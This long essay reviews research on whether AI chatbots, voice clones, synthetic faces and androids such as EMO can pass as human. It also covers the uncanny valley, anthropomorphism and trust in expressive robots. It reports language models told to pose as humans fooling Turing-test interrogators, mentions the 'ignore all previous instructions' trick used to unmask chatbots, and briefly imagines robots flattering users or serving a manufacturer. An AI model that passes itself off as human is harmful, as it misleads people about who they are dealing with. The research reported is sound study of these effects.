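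In the original experiments, 126 students and 158 online workers took turns as interrogators and as human witnesses. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine in separate windows for five minutes, then had to choose which was the person. For the longer version, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people, gave them fifteen minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, with GPT-5. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention.

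| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 scored well above that because the interrogators chose whichever witness better fitted their idea of a human, and the model had instructions for fitting it. Jones and Bergen remark that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play a shy nineteen-year-old.

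Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. People who often used chatbots did no better than anyone else.

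The interrogators knew that one witness in each pair was a machine, so they were as suspicious as anyone is likely to be, and they still failed to identify it. These models are now old, and newer ones could presumably do at least as well if asked to pose as a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human.

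### Voices

Recordings of cloned voices are also hard to detect. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same speaker about 80 percent of the time and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect like GPT-4.5's, in which the imitation seems more human than real people do, but did not find it for voices.

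Brief practice may not help people much in recognizing synthetic speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a March 2026 study, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech, but the listeners got no better at telling it from real speech. The researchers hope better training could teach people to use the differences their brains already register.

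Conversation is harder to imitate than reading aloud. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and answer in speech. They recorded 28 people from ten countries and regions talking with the systems in English or Chinese, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 participants then made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a person. They took the systems for human in 7 to 31 percent of cases, and recognized real people as human in 87 percent of cases in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

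The machines failed even though the researchers had made things easier for them by evening out the pauses between speakers and removing recordings in which a system identified itself as a machine. The researchers also removed many of the human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't yet handle those. In a live conversation, a slow answer or a clumsy interruption would be another clue that the speaker was a machine.

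The systems came close to the human standard in remembering what had been said and staying on the subject, but their delivery fell short. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They also agreed, apologized and thanked people too much. For example, they might call a plan to spend five days in Korea an amazing choice. Both sets of results can be true because a clone has to reproduce the sound of a voice, while a conversational system also has to decide how a person would say each sentence.

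Participants who knew AI well were right 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.2 percent for those who knew it least. Jones and Bergen did not find this difference with text. Speech may give experienced listeners clues that text does not. But the researchers collected the judgments by September 2025, so all the systems are more than a year old. Developers can work on breaths, fillers and stress, so the 7 to 31 percent range may well be out of date.

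### Faces on a screen

Still pictures of faces are the easiest part of a human likeness to fake. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often judge synthetic faces to be more realistic than real ones. In the study, 283 "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, were better at spotting the fakes than 381 ordinary participants.

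*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, a paper from October 2025, reports that knowing a face does little to help people spot a fake image of it. The researchers used ChatGPT's image generator to make new pictures of celebrities. They showed the images at a reasonable size and did not allow mobile phones because they suspected that viewing conditions matter, so the fakes would presumably be even harder to detect on a phone.

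Moving faces are harder to make. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on a system that generates talking-head videos, includes a test by its developers in which annotators saw a real recording next to a generated one. They picked out the real video 77.8 percent of the time. The paper also points out that in 61.1 percent of cases at least one of three annotators was fooled, but most of that follows from having three annotators. If each independently went wrong 22.2 percent of the time, at least one would go wrong in

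$$1 - 0.778^3 \approx 0.53,$$

or 53 percent of cases. The first figure is the more informative one. It shows that trained viewers with the real video next to the fake could usually tell, though far from always. Someone with only the fake in front of them would have less to go on.

### Combining the parts in one body

Conversation held androids back in 2007. Ishiguro and Nishio wrote that AI could not sustain a long, humanlike exchange, so they had a human operator control the geminoid. Two decades later, the situation has almost reversed. A language model can pass for a person in fifteen minutes of typing, a cloned voice can read its words aloud, and a synthetic face can speak them on a screen, but an android still has to reproduce a speaking face with motors and silicone.

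To be mistaken for a person, a robot would also have to hold a conversation in real time. While someone is talking, it must follow the words, notice when the person is about to finish, and work out an answer. It must then speak the answer while moving its lips, eyes, head and hands to match. If the other person laughs or interrupts, it has to adjust its answer, voice and movements together. EMO's two best-known skills, smiling along with a person and moving its lips to speech, come from separate studies, and neither skill amounts to holding a conversation.

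*SocialHumanoid* (September 2026), the most recent work on bodies, describes a humanoid that answers a spoken request with speech and matching whole-body gestures. The person and the robot take turns. The researchers asked viewers to judge whether they could recognize an emotion from the robot's movements, with and without sound. This test doesn't measure whether viewers would mistake the robot for a person.

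Combining channels is harder than the separate results suggest, because one failure can be enough to reveal the robot. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's looks, movement, voice, conversation and touch would each pass with 80 percent of observers, and that the five are independent. The robot would then pass on all five with about 33 percent of observers ($0.8^5$). Real channels aren't independent. A good conversation may distract people from stiff eyelids, but a lifelike voice may make a stiff face more obvious. Martina Mara said of EMO that people respond to how well the whole face fits together.

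The clues that gave androids away in the past have not all aged equally:

- **Head and eyes.** These still look like the weakest point. Science News Explores found EMO's lips very lifelike but its head and eye movements "still a bit jerky". In a 2017 brain-imaging study, *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement*, watching an android produced more activity in a region involved in smooth movement than watching the person it copied. The researchers put this down to the android's slight jerkiness. Eyes have a further problem, since Ishiguro and Nishio found their wet surface and outer corners difficult to reproduce.
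- **Skin.** The same two researchers said that no one could tell their silicone skin from the real thing in photographs. But it lost its flexibility after a year or two and did not stretch well over large joint movements. EMO's bluish skin gives it away on purpose.
- **Breathing.** The geminoid's computer added breathing and blinking automatically, and varied them depending on whether the robot was speaking or listening. A talking android would also need audible breaths that match the movement of its chest.
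- **Hands.** *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021) reviews tests in which people held a stylus moved by either a person or a program. They could almost always tell when it was a person, so the researchers made the task harder by adding noise to the human's movements. The stylus moved along a single line. A real handshake adds warmth, skin and grip, all of which a robot would have to get right.
- **Gait.** IRON suggests that a smooth walk is no longer a safe sign of a human being. Timing can still go wrong, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points to robots that move at the same speed through easy and difficult parts of a task, or hesitate for no visible reason.
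- **Noise.** Ishiguro drove his androids with compressed air because geared electric motors sounded like a robot. AheadForm, the company of EMO's lead author, uses a very quiet electric motor in its head Xuan, according to SlashGear's *China's AI Robots Are Shocking The World With Their Humanoid Characteristics*.

Of the two robots with the most convincing bodies, Repliee had a face that could pass for human in a two-second glimpse, but it couldn't walk because its air compressor was as big as a refrigerator. The other, IRON, could walk but had no face.

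### How common the robots are

Even a perfect android would not give most people much reason to doubt the person in front of them, because almost everyone they meet is human. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let $r$ be the share of conversation partners who are robots, and $p$ the share of robots that look human to the observer. If all real people look human, the probability that a human-looking partner is a robot is

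$$P(\text{robot} \mid \text{looks human}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-r)}.$$

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number. If half of all robots pass on sight ($p = 0.5$), the formula gives about 1 in 2 million when one partner in a million is a robot, and about 0.5 percent when one in a hundred is. If every robot passed, the probability with one robot in a million partners would only double, to 1 in a million. Increasing the share of robots from one in a million partners to one in a hundred raises the probability about ten thousand times.

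The relevant figure is robots' share of encounters, not their share of the population. A single android at a hotel reception desk might meet hundreds of people a day, and a guest there has more reason to wonder whether they are facing a robot than someone at a bus stop does. At a robot exhibition where half the figures are machines, the same formula gives one in three. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's test were in a similar position, because they knew that exactly half of the witnesses were machines.

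Suspecting that someone is a robot is also unreliable when robots are rare. In the English part of the voice test, listeners mistook real people for machines 13 percent of the time. If someone made that mistake as often in daily life and caught 90 percent of robots, and one conversation partner in a million were a robot, only about one in 144,000 partners who seemed robotic would be one. If one partner in a hundred were a robot, about 6.5 percent of those who seemed robotic would be. The listeners were playing a game of spotting machines, so they were probably quicker to suspect than most people would be. Still, as long as robots are rare, someone who seems a bit mechanical is almost certainly a person who is stiff or tired.

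In answer to Live Science, looking at someone never makes it completely certain that they are human, but the remaining doubt is tiny in an ordinary meeting in person. Whether that changes "soon" depends on how many lifelike robots people sell and where they put them, as well as on how realistic the lip movements become.

On a video call, a person can't touch the other party and usually sees only a head and shoulders, at whatever quality the connection allows. The other party doesn't need to be a robot, because software can generate the face and voice. The software still has to respond without delay, which the tests with recorded clips did not require. But one program can make thousands of calls, so the number of such callers doesn't depend on how many robots a factory can build.

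## Unease and the attribution of a mind

People can see immediately that EMO is a machine and still find its face unpleasant, or feel that somebody is looking out of it. These reactions may be related, even though the first pushes people away from a robot and the second draws them toward it, because a leading explanation of the unease is that people sense a mind where they don't expect one. Engineers mostly treat the unease as a defect to remove. Hu and colleagues end their discussion by placing EMO "one step closer to crossing the uncanny valley", and Lipson told The Debrief that he thinks it is on the path to crossing it.

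### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor in Tokyo, described the uncanny valley in 1970 in an oil company's magazine. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorized English translation, plots how much affinity people feel for a thing against how humanlike it is. (Earlier translations rendered his Japanese word for affinity, *shinwakan*, as "familiarity.") An industrial robot sits near the origin because it looks little like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs sits higher. Affinity rises with likeness to a first peak, plunges below zero for things that look almost human, and climbs to a second, higher peak at a healthy living person.

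Mori places a prosthetic hand with veins and fingerprints near the bottom of the uncanny valley. Someone mistakes it for a real hand, shakes it, and recoils from its cold, boneless grip. The hand becomes eerie when the person discovers it is artificial, so the unease follows the deception. Mori also places a corpse in the valley. He suspected that the feeling is part of an instinct for self-preservation that protects us from nearby dangers, such as dead bodies and other species.

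Mori thought movement would make the peaks higher and the valley deeper. His example was a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that smiled with 29 artificial muscles. At half speed, the smile turned creepy. *No Place for Robots*, a rereading of the Japanese text, notes that Mori used one word for the ordinary smile and another for the creepy grin. If he was right, a face that looks fine in a photograph can become unsettling when it speaks.

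Mori had no measurements when he proposed the uncanny valley, and no realistic androids existed. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that the valley was an intuition, that he had disliked wax figures since childhood, and that he had meant it more as advice to designers than as science. He advised them to stop at the first peak, before the valley, and still did at 85. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, interprets him as holding that androids cannot become indistinguishable from people. If so, EMO's builders could not get past the valley by making the robot more realistic. Mori was less firm in the interview with Kageki. He said that HRP-4C, a Japanese humanoid, had crossed the valley, then added that it might still be a bit eerie.

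### Why an almost human face might disturb people

Alexander Diel, a neuroscientist in Essen who studies social robots, attributed the uncanny valley to prediction error in an interview with Science News Explores. Prediction error is the brain's response to something that doesn't fit an expected pattern. People have so much practice with faces that they notice small departures from what they expect. The Kavli Foundation's *Your Brain on Androids* describes a brain-imaging study that looked for such a response in 20 people. They watched a person, the android Repliee Q2, and the same android stripped to its metal parts. The person and the bare machine moved as their appearance suggested, but the intact android looked human and moved like a machine, and the brain responded to it differently than to the other two.

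Mori was unimpressed by evidence from brain activity. He thought the activity changes because people feel eerie, so the change doesn't explain the feeling. Another weakness of prediction error as an explanation is that almost anything unpleasant violates some expectation. Researchers can test the explanation only if they say in advance which expectation a face will violate and by how much.

A second explanation is that unease comes from difficulty deciding what a thing is. A face halfway between doll and person fits neither category well, and the effort of choosing feels bad. If so, unease should peak where people find it hardest to choose. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared this idea with eight other classes of theory by having 136 people rate pictures for eeriness and coldness. Uncertainty about category predicted only three of the nine significant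 effects. Configural processing, the idea that people perceive a face as an arrangement of parts and react badly when the arrangement is slightly wrong, predicted eight, the most of any theory. Diel and MacDorman caution that such counts depend partly on which hypotheses the researchers choose. Animals and houses could look eerie too, which is hard to explain with a theory that concerns only likeness to humans.

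Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, link the unease to the kind of mind people attribute to a machine. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel and sense. People readily attribute some agency to machines but don't expect them to have experience, so in this account a robot becomes unnerving when its face suggests that it can feel.

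In their first experiment, participants who watched a video of a robot's humanlike face felt more uneasy than those who saw the robot from behind, with its wiring exposed, and they also credited it with more capacity to feel. In the second, which showed no face, participants read about a supercomputer, and the version that could feel disturbed them more than the version that could plan. The third tested the reverse case with a photograph of a man, whom people found unnerving when they read that he could not feel. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for robots in *The uncanny of mind in a machine*.

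People might also become uneasy when they stop attributing a mind to something that first seemed to have one. In *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, Wang, Cheong and colleagues showed people faces for different lengths of time and asked how alive they looked. Android faces looked less alive the longer people saw them, while ratings of human and plainly mechanical faces did not change. An android may pass for a living person at first glance, and the eeriness may set in as that impression fades, as it does in Mori's handshake example.

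Improving EMO's lip movements would have different effects under these accounts. If a mismatch causes the unease, more accurate lip movements should reduce it by removing one mismatch. If the suggestion of feeling causes it, a more expressive face could make it worse. If people become uneasy when they stop attributing a mind to the robot, a sufficiently convincing face would no longer disturb them, but they would continue to attribute a mind to it.

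### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, collected 247 measured effects from 72 studies. Because the studies used different scales, they converted each difference into standard deviations. Where the same people had rated two kinds of figure, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, they calculated

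$$d=\frac{m_1-m_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1+s_2)},\qquad g=d\left(1-\frac{3}{4\,\mathrm{df}-1}\right).$$

The second step corrects the upward bias in effect sizes from small studies. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of participants, so with 30 people the correction reduces the estimate by less than 3 percent. The average $g$ was 1.01, which counts as large. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 84 percent of ratings of the more comfortable figure would be better than the average rating of the uncanny one.

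The true effect is probably smaller. The least precise studies reported the biggest effects, and without them the average fell to 0.68. Another 26 studies met the other criteria but did not report enough data to calculate an effect, mostly when they had found nothing significant. But Diel and colleagues checked the distribution of p-values and concluded that the effect is real.

It is less clear that the effect applies to robots like EMO. Many of the studies used distorted faces or blends of two photographs. Distorting faces produced the largest average effect, 1.46, but few people doubt that a distorted face looks disturbing. Only one paper in the collection had people meet robots in person, and its effect was not significant. The effect was also not significant in the three studies that compared existing robots or characters under standardized conditions, though it still averaged 0.82.

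Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, kept to real robots, which people had met or seen in photographs and videos. They used only studies with the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales, and combined 131 evaluations by 3,556 people. They then predicted likability $L$ from human likeness $A$ with a curve that can rise, fall and rise again:

$$L=b_0+b_1A+b_2A^2+b_3A^3.$$

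Likability rose with human likeness and leveled off, without dropping, about three quarters of the way along the scale. But hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, and a third of the evaluations concerned NAO, a small plastic robot that is clearly artificial. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley, because the studies did not cover the range of human likeness where it is predicted to occur.

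They found no support for Mori's idea that movement strengthens the effect. People rated moving robots as more humanlike but no more likable than still ones, and the curve had much the same shape for both. This test was weak because only 19 evaluations involved still robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed about whether a robot had moved. People did like communicating robots more than mute ones.

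The two results are compatible because liking and eeriness are different feelings. Someone may like a character in an animated film and still find the animation creepy. Diel and colleagues therefore consider liking a poor measure of the uncanny valley and recommend asking directly about eeriness. People find many almost human images eerie, but it is still unclear whether they dislike the best android more than a cheerful plastic robot.

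### Would accurate lips avoid the valley?

Hu and colleagues write that without synchronized lips, even an advanced humanoid will seem lifeless and fall into the uncanny valley. In support, they cite Mori's essay, which reports no data, and the meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues, who could not confirm that there is a drop.

They also write that a mismatch between lips and sound feels unsettling, and support this with research on the McGurk effect. McGurk and MacDonald (1976) introduced the effect in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*. They played the sound "ba" over a film of a woman mouthing "ga", and nearly all the adults heard "da". With their eyes closed, people hear "ba" again. The brain combines sound and sight into a single syllable, although later researchers found that some people experience the effect far more often than others.

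The McGurk effect is good evidence that lips matter for understanding speech, but it has little to do with unease. In McGurk and MacDonald's film, a voice says "ba" while the lips say "ga". Someone who experiences the effect hears an ordinary "da" and usually notices nothing odd. If EMO doesn't quite close its lips on a B, it creates a similar mismatch, so some listeners might hear the wrong consonant without finding the robot creepy.

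According to a broadcasting recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union, BT.1359 (1998), viewers start to notice a mismatch when the sound comes about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. By that standard, most people would not notice the one-frame shift that quadrupled EMO's error score, while a shift of half a second would be obvious. In *The effect of onset asynchrony in audio-visual speech and the uncanny valley in virtual characters* (2015), Tinwell, Grimshaw and Nabi found that a lifelike talking head seemed more uncanny the further its lips and voice drifted apart, especially when the voice came first. This is fair support for the builders' claim that bad timing does harm. But viewers found the virtual head more uncanny than a filmed human regardless of timing, so good timing does not remove all the unease.

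Diel and colleagues describe two experiments that support Mara's point that the whole face has to fit together. In one, people became stricter about facial proportions as a face looked more human. In the other, exaggerated expressions seemed stranger on realistic faces than on simple ones. Better lips might therefore make viewers judge the rest of EMO more strictly, including its slightly jerky head and eyes. Lipson may be right that the lips were the worst part of earlier robot faces, but fixing them could draw attention to the next worst part.

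Nobody seems to have measured unease toward EMO. The 2026 paper contains no ratings of eeriness or comfort. The only evidence seems to be journalists' impressions, which conflict. The writer for Science News Explores found the androids Sophia and Ameca creepy but did not get that feeling when EMO sang, while BGR called the same robot's video unnerving. The team could test this properly with little effort by showing its survey videos to new viewers and asking how eerie each one looks, with a filmed person for comparison.

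### Seeing a mind in a machine

People can anthropomorphize a machine, or credit it with human traits such as feelings, while knowing that it is a machine. For example, a man who apologizes to his robot vacuum cleaner for stepping on it knows that it is a vacuum cleaner. He may believe that it minds being stepped on, half believe it, or just be in the habit of apologizing when he steps on something that moves.

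Some questionnaires do not separate how lifelike a robot seems from whether it seems to have a mind. The anthropomorphism scale in the Godspeed questionnaire, for example, averages ratings of how natural, lifelike and conscious a robot seems, so a robot can score higher because it moves elegantly. The IDAQ asks more specifically about free will, consciousness and emotion. *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* reports that, before the experiment with the android of Albert Einstein, 392 students answered a version of the IDAQ after watching videos of the android and of a man making the same faces.

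| Trait | Ordinary machine | Android | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Car, 0.72 | 3.19 | Fish, 5.7 |
| Consciousness | Average robot, 1.45 | 3.27 | Reptile, 6.43 |
| Emotions | Television set, 1.21 | 4.25 | Cheetah, 7.14 |

The students rated the man far higher than the android overall (7.39 against 3.55). They had no doubt that the android was a machine, but they rated it higher on emotion than any other manufactured item on the list. Students who tended to attribute minds to technology saw less difference between the android and the man, so some of the effect depends on the viewer.

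Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed in *On Seeing Human* that three things determine how much people anthropomorphize:

- **Knowledge about people.** Everyone knows from the inside what it is like to be human, and this knowledge comes to mind first. A face or a voice makes it come to mind sooner.
- **The wish to understand and predict.** When a machine behaves unpredictably, "it wants to" is a convenient explanation.
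- **The wish for company.** Lonely people are more likely to find a companion in a pet or a device.

EMO's face acts mainly through the first of these. The third depends on the person facing the robot and matters for lasting bonds with machines.

### Social rules, or a kind of puppet

Reeves and Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people follow social rules with machines without thinking about it. In their best-known experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one, just as people are kinder when a colleague asks them in person how he or she did. The participants were experienced computer users who denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

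Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory no longer applies to desktop computers. She suggested that people may treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Humanoid robots are still new to almost everybody, so the theory may apply to them today and less so later. Unlike desktop computers, however, humanoid robots have faces, which may lead people to keep treating them socially.

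Clark and Fischer (2023) gave a rival account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, comparing a social robot to a puppet or an actor. A theatergoer sees both an actor and Hamlet, and knows the actor is unharmed when Hamlet dies. Similarly, they argue, someone talking to a robot is aware of three things: the raw machine, the machine as a depiction, and the character it depicts. The person talks to the character but knows that designers and owners are responsible for what the machine does. This explains how people can chat warmly with a robot and then switch it off without remorse.

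The journal published the article with many replies. Petersen and Almor's reply is titled *Anthropomorphism, not depiction, explains interaction with social robots*. Clark and Fischer's account requires the user to recognize that somebody made the robot to portray a character, which young children or people with dementia may not do. Eng, Yam and Gray titled their reply *People treat social robots as real social agents*. I think the strongest argument for their view would be that a robot's actions have real effects.

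Unlike the character Hamlet, a care robot could give a patient the wrong pills, and nobody would then say that it had only depicted a nurse. The comparison with an actor is also weaker for a robot that composes its own answers, because no author wrote its lines.

Even so, the depiction account explains, as the others do not, why people often enjoy responding to a robot even when they know what it is, as they do with films. It also makes the worry about EMO more precise, because the danger would arise when users forget that they are responding to a depiction.

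### What faces, stories and words add

In the main experiments with the Einstein android, electrodes on people's cheeks and brows recorded the small muscle movements of a smile or frown. People copied the android's expressions when it was in the room with them, although they found it unsettling and knew that it had no intentions. When it appeared on video, only those who considered it humanlike copied it. *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* therefore treats responding to a face, feeling at ease with it, and believing in a mind behind it as separate things. Lipson's smile back at his robot is consistent with this result, since it shows that he responds to the robot's face but is little evidence of whether he believes the robot has feelings.

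The wider evidence on humanlike design is mixed. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robot, but they did not reliably increase empathy, perceived safety or task performance.

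A story can make people care about a robot that has no face. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a Hexbug, a crawling toy about the size of a beetle, with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the experimenters had first given the toy a name and a short life story, and the story had more effect on people with a strong tendency to empathize. The name "EMO" and descriptions of a robot that learns like a child may influence an audience in the same way before the robot's face moves.

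Hu told reporters that combining a lifelike face with a language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini can deepen the emotional effect of an interaction, and TechSpot's *This humanoid robot learned realistic lip movements by watching YouTube* adds that it strengthens "the illusion of shared understanding". People also attribute minds to chatbots without faces. Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) found that about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. Frequent users were more likely to think so, which suggests that familiarity does not dispel the impression.

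Fewer studies have examined language models in robot bodies. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), 32 people used the same kind of model through text, a voice and a social robot. The robot was better at building a connection, but it also led people to expect more sophisticated gestures and expressions and made some of them anxious. The study was small and did not vary the realism of the face, so it can't show how much a mouth like EMO's would add to these effects.

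In one of the test clips that Hu and colleagues used, EMO's words conflicted with the impression its face gave. The robot said that it was incapable of emotions and consciousness and that its design was "not to feel or be conscious", yet 72 percent of viewers preferred the new lip movements in this clip, the highest share for any clip. Hu and colleagues did not ask viewers whether they believed the statement, or whether convincing lip movements made it harder to believe.

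### Unease as a warning

If unease keeps people on their guard, removing it may do them a disservice. The argument has four premises:

1. An almost human face makes people uneasy.
2. Uneasy people are more careful with the machine.
3. The unease appears where there is something to be careful about.
4. Better faces remove the unease and leave the danger in place.

There is good evidence that almost human faces cause unease in pictures, but little evidence that they do so in robots that are physically present. Some people don't feel this unease at all. It seems to develop only around the age of nine, so the youngest children, whom Hu and colleagues count among the most vulnerable, would already lack it as a warning.

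It is doubtful that unease makes people careful. In the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed, people avoided uncanny figures and spent less time looking at them. But they did not reliably end an encounter sooner, and those who ended one blamed boredom more than nerves. The amount of money they entrusted to a figure in an investment game also did not differ significantly, although reliance on robots involves much more than first impressions. The people who mimicked the Einstein android did so even though it unsettled them.

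The link between unease and danger is the weakest part of the argument. Mori's instinct would protect people from corpses and predators, not from a robot that sells things to lonely customers. A friendly cartoon face causes no unease, which is why Diel recommended to Science News Explores that designers use simple smileys on a screen, but a robot with such a face could still flatter its owner or pass on secrets. Conversely, a harmless android with stiff eyelids frightens people. Gray and Wegner's account offers the best case for treating unease as a warning, since the unease would at least arise when a machine seems to feel, but it is just as strong toward a person whom others wrongly believe to be unfeeling.

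Better faces probably remove some of the unease, though nobody has tested this with EMO. Ordinary contact also helps. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had people meet the same robots repeatedly, and the robots seemed less eerie over time, regardless of their appearance. Ishiguro's visitors relaxed after a short conversation with his android double. Someone who talks to a robot every day may therefore stop feeling uneasy within a few visits, even if its lip movements never improve.

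## Trust and overtrust

People who are used to a robot's face still have to decide whether to follow its suggestions. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) gives the field's usual definition of trust as a willingness to rely on another under uncertainty and risk. Letting a robot say which pill to take before breakfast requires much more trust than letting it pick the background music, where little can go wrong.

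People's stated trust in a robot may not match their behavior. In *Who will you imitate?*, a school study, children played an imitation game with the small humanoid Nao. Most said afterwards that they had copied the robot, but video showed that they copied its odd movements less than they claimed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right. A questionnaire can therefore show how people rate a robot, but researchers have to watch people make decisions to learn whether they rely on it.

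Trust in a robot's competence also differs from trust in its goodwill. A care robot might give the correct dose for every drug and still recommend the brand that pays its manufacturer. A patient could rightly trust the doses but would be wrong to assume the robot was on his side. Any goodwill belongs to the people who own and program the robot, but the patient sees the robot's face instead of them. Most experiments test trust in competence or mix the two. The EMO paper's warning about "unsuspecting users" is at least as much about goodwill, so these experiments don't address it very well.

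### How much trust is too much

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its performance warrants. People who trust it too little ignore good advice or waste time checking it, while those who trust it too much follow bad advice.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose someone makes the right decision 80 percent of the time and has a robot that is right 70 percent of the time. If she hands over a share $h$ of her decisions, without regard to how hard they are, her accuracy is

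$$A(h) = 0.8\,(1-h) + 0.7\,h = 0.8 - 0.1\,h.$$

When she hands the robot 20 percent of her decisions, she is right 78 percent of the time. If a friendlier face leads her to hand it 60 percent, she is right only 74 percent of the time, although the robot's advice is no worse. With a robot that is right 90 percent of the time, the same face would raise her accuracy from 82 to 86 percent. So a face that makes people rely more on a robot can help or harm them, depending on how reliable the robot is, and they can't judge that from its face.

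It also matters which decisions she hands over. Suppose a fifth of them are hard, and she gets 40 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones right, for 80 percent overall. If she hands only the hard ones to the robot, which is right 70 percent of the time, the overall share of right decisions rises to 86 percent, better than either would do alone. If the robot's friendly face leads her to hand over half of the easy ones too, the share falls to 78 percent.

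### The robot that started interrupting

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Robotics* in July, reports an unusually thorough experiment on how people lose trust in an expressive robot. Fifty men talked face to face with Pepper, a commercial humanoid with big black eyes and a small, fixed mouth. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met one that followed the same script but stayed motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions.

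Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes sessions of about two and a half hours. Each man went through three rounds, which began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he had not picked. Finally, he ranked five paintings and could change his ranking after hearing Pepper's critique. Pepper made sense in the first two rounds, but in the third it strayed off the subject, interrupted, gave illogical reasons for its choices and asked the man to repeat himself.

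The team took four kinds of measurement. A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen levels at the front of the brain. The researchers took saliva samples three times to measure oxytocin, a hormone whose levels tend to be higher among friends, relatives and couples. The men filled in a questionnaire about trust after each round, and the researchers used video to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's advice.

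Reported trust fell sharply with both versions once the errors began, and Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The versions differed in how the measurements were related. With the expressive Pepper, two brain regions involved in noticing broken rules and working out other people's intentions became more active and more closely coordinated. Closer coordination was associated with higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin with lower trust, and lower trust with less influence on the man's decisions. With the motionless Pepper, this chain of associations was missing, and men who said they had lost trust in it were not especially likely to stop taking its advice.

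The researchers conclude that people treated the expressive robot's errors as bad manners and the motionless robot's as a malfunction. They interpret the oxytocin as a sign of vigilance because it accompanied suspicion. That is plausible, but they call their analysis of the chain exploratory, and correlations can't show that each step caused the next.

Accounts of the study differ on how much expressiveness added to the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in the expressive robot fell "faster and more dramatically". The researchers' own article for a general audience, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), also has "faster" in its title, but its text says that errors damaged trust in both versions and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled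 them. The questionnaires could hardly have measured how fast trust fell, because the men completed only one after the errors began. The paper's abstract makes the more cautious claim that expressiveness amplified the effects of errors.

The errors came in the last round of a long session, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the fall in trust. Topoglu and colleagues checked their main pattern with the order varied and found what they call "small, directionally consistent support". All the participants were young men, and the sensor reached only the front of the brain. Pepper looks like a toy and expressed itself through gestures, nods and glances, so the study doesn't show what effect a silicone face with moving lips would have had.

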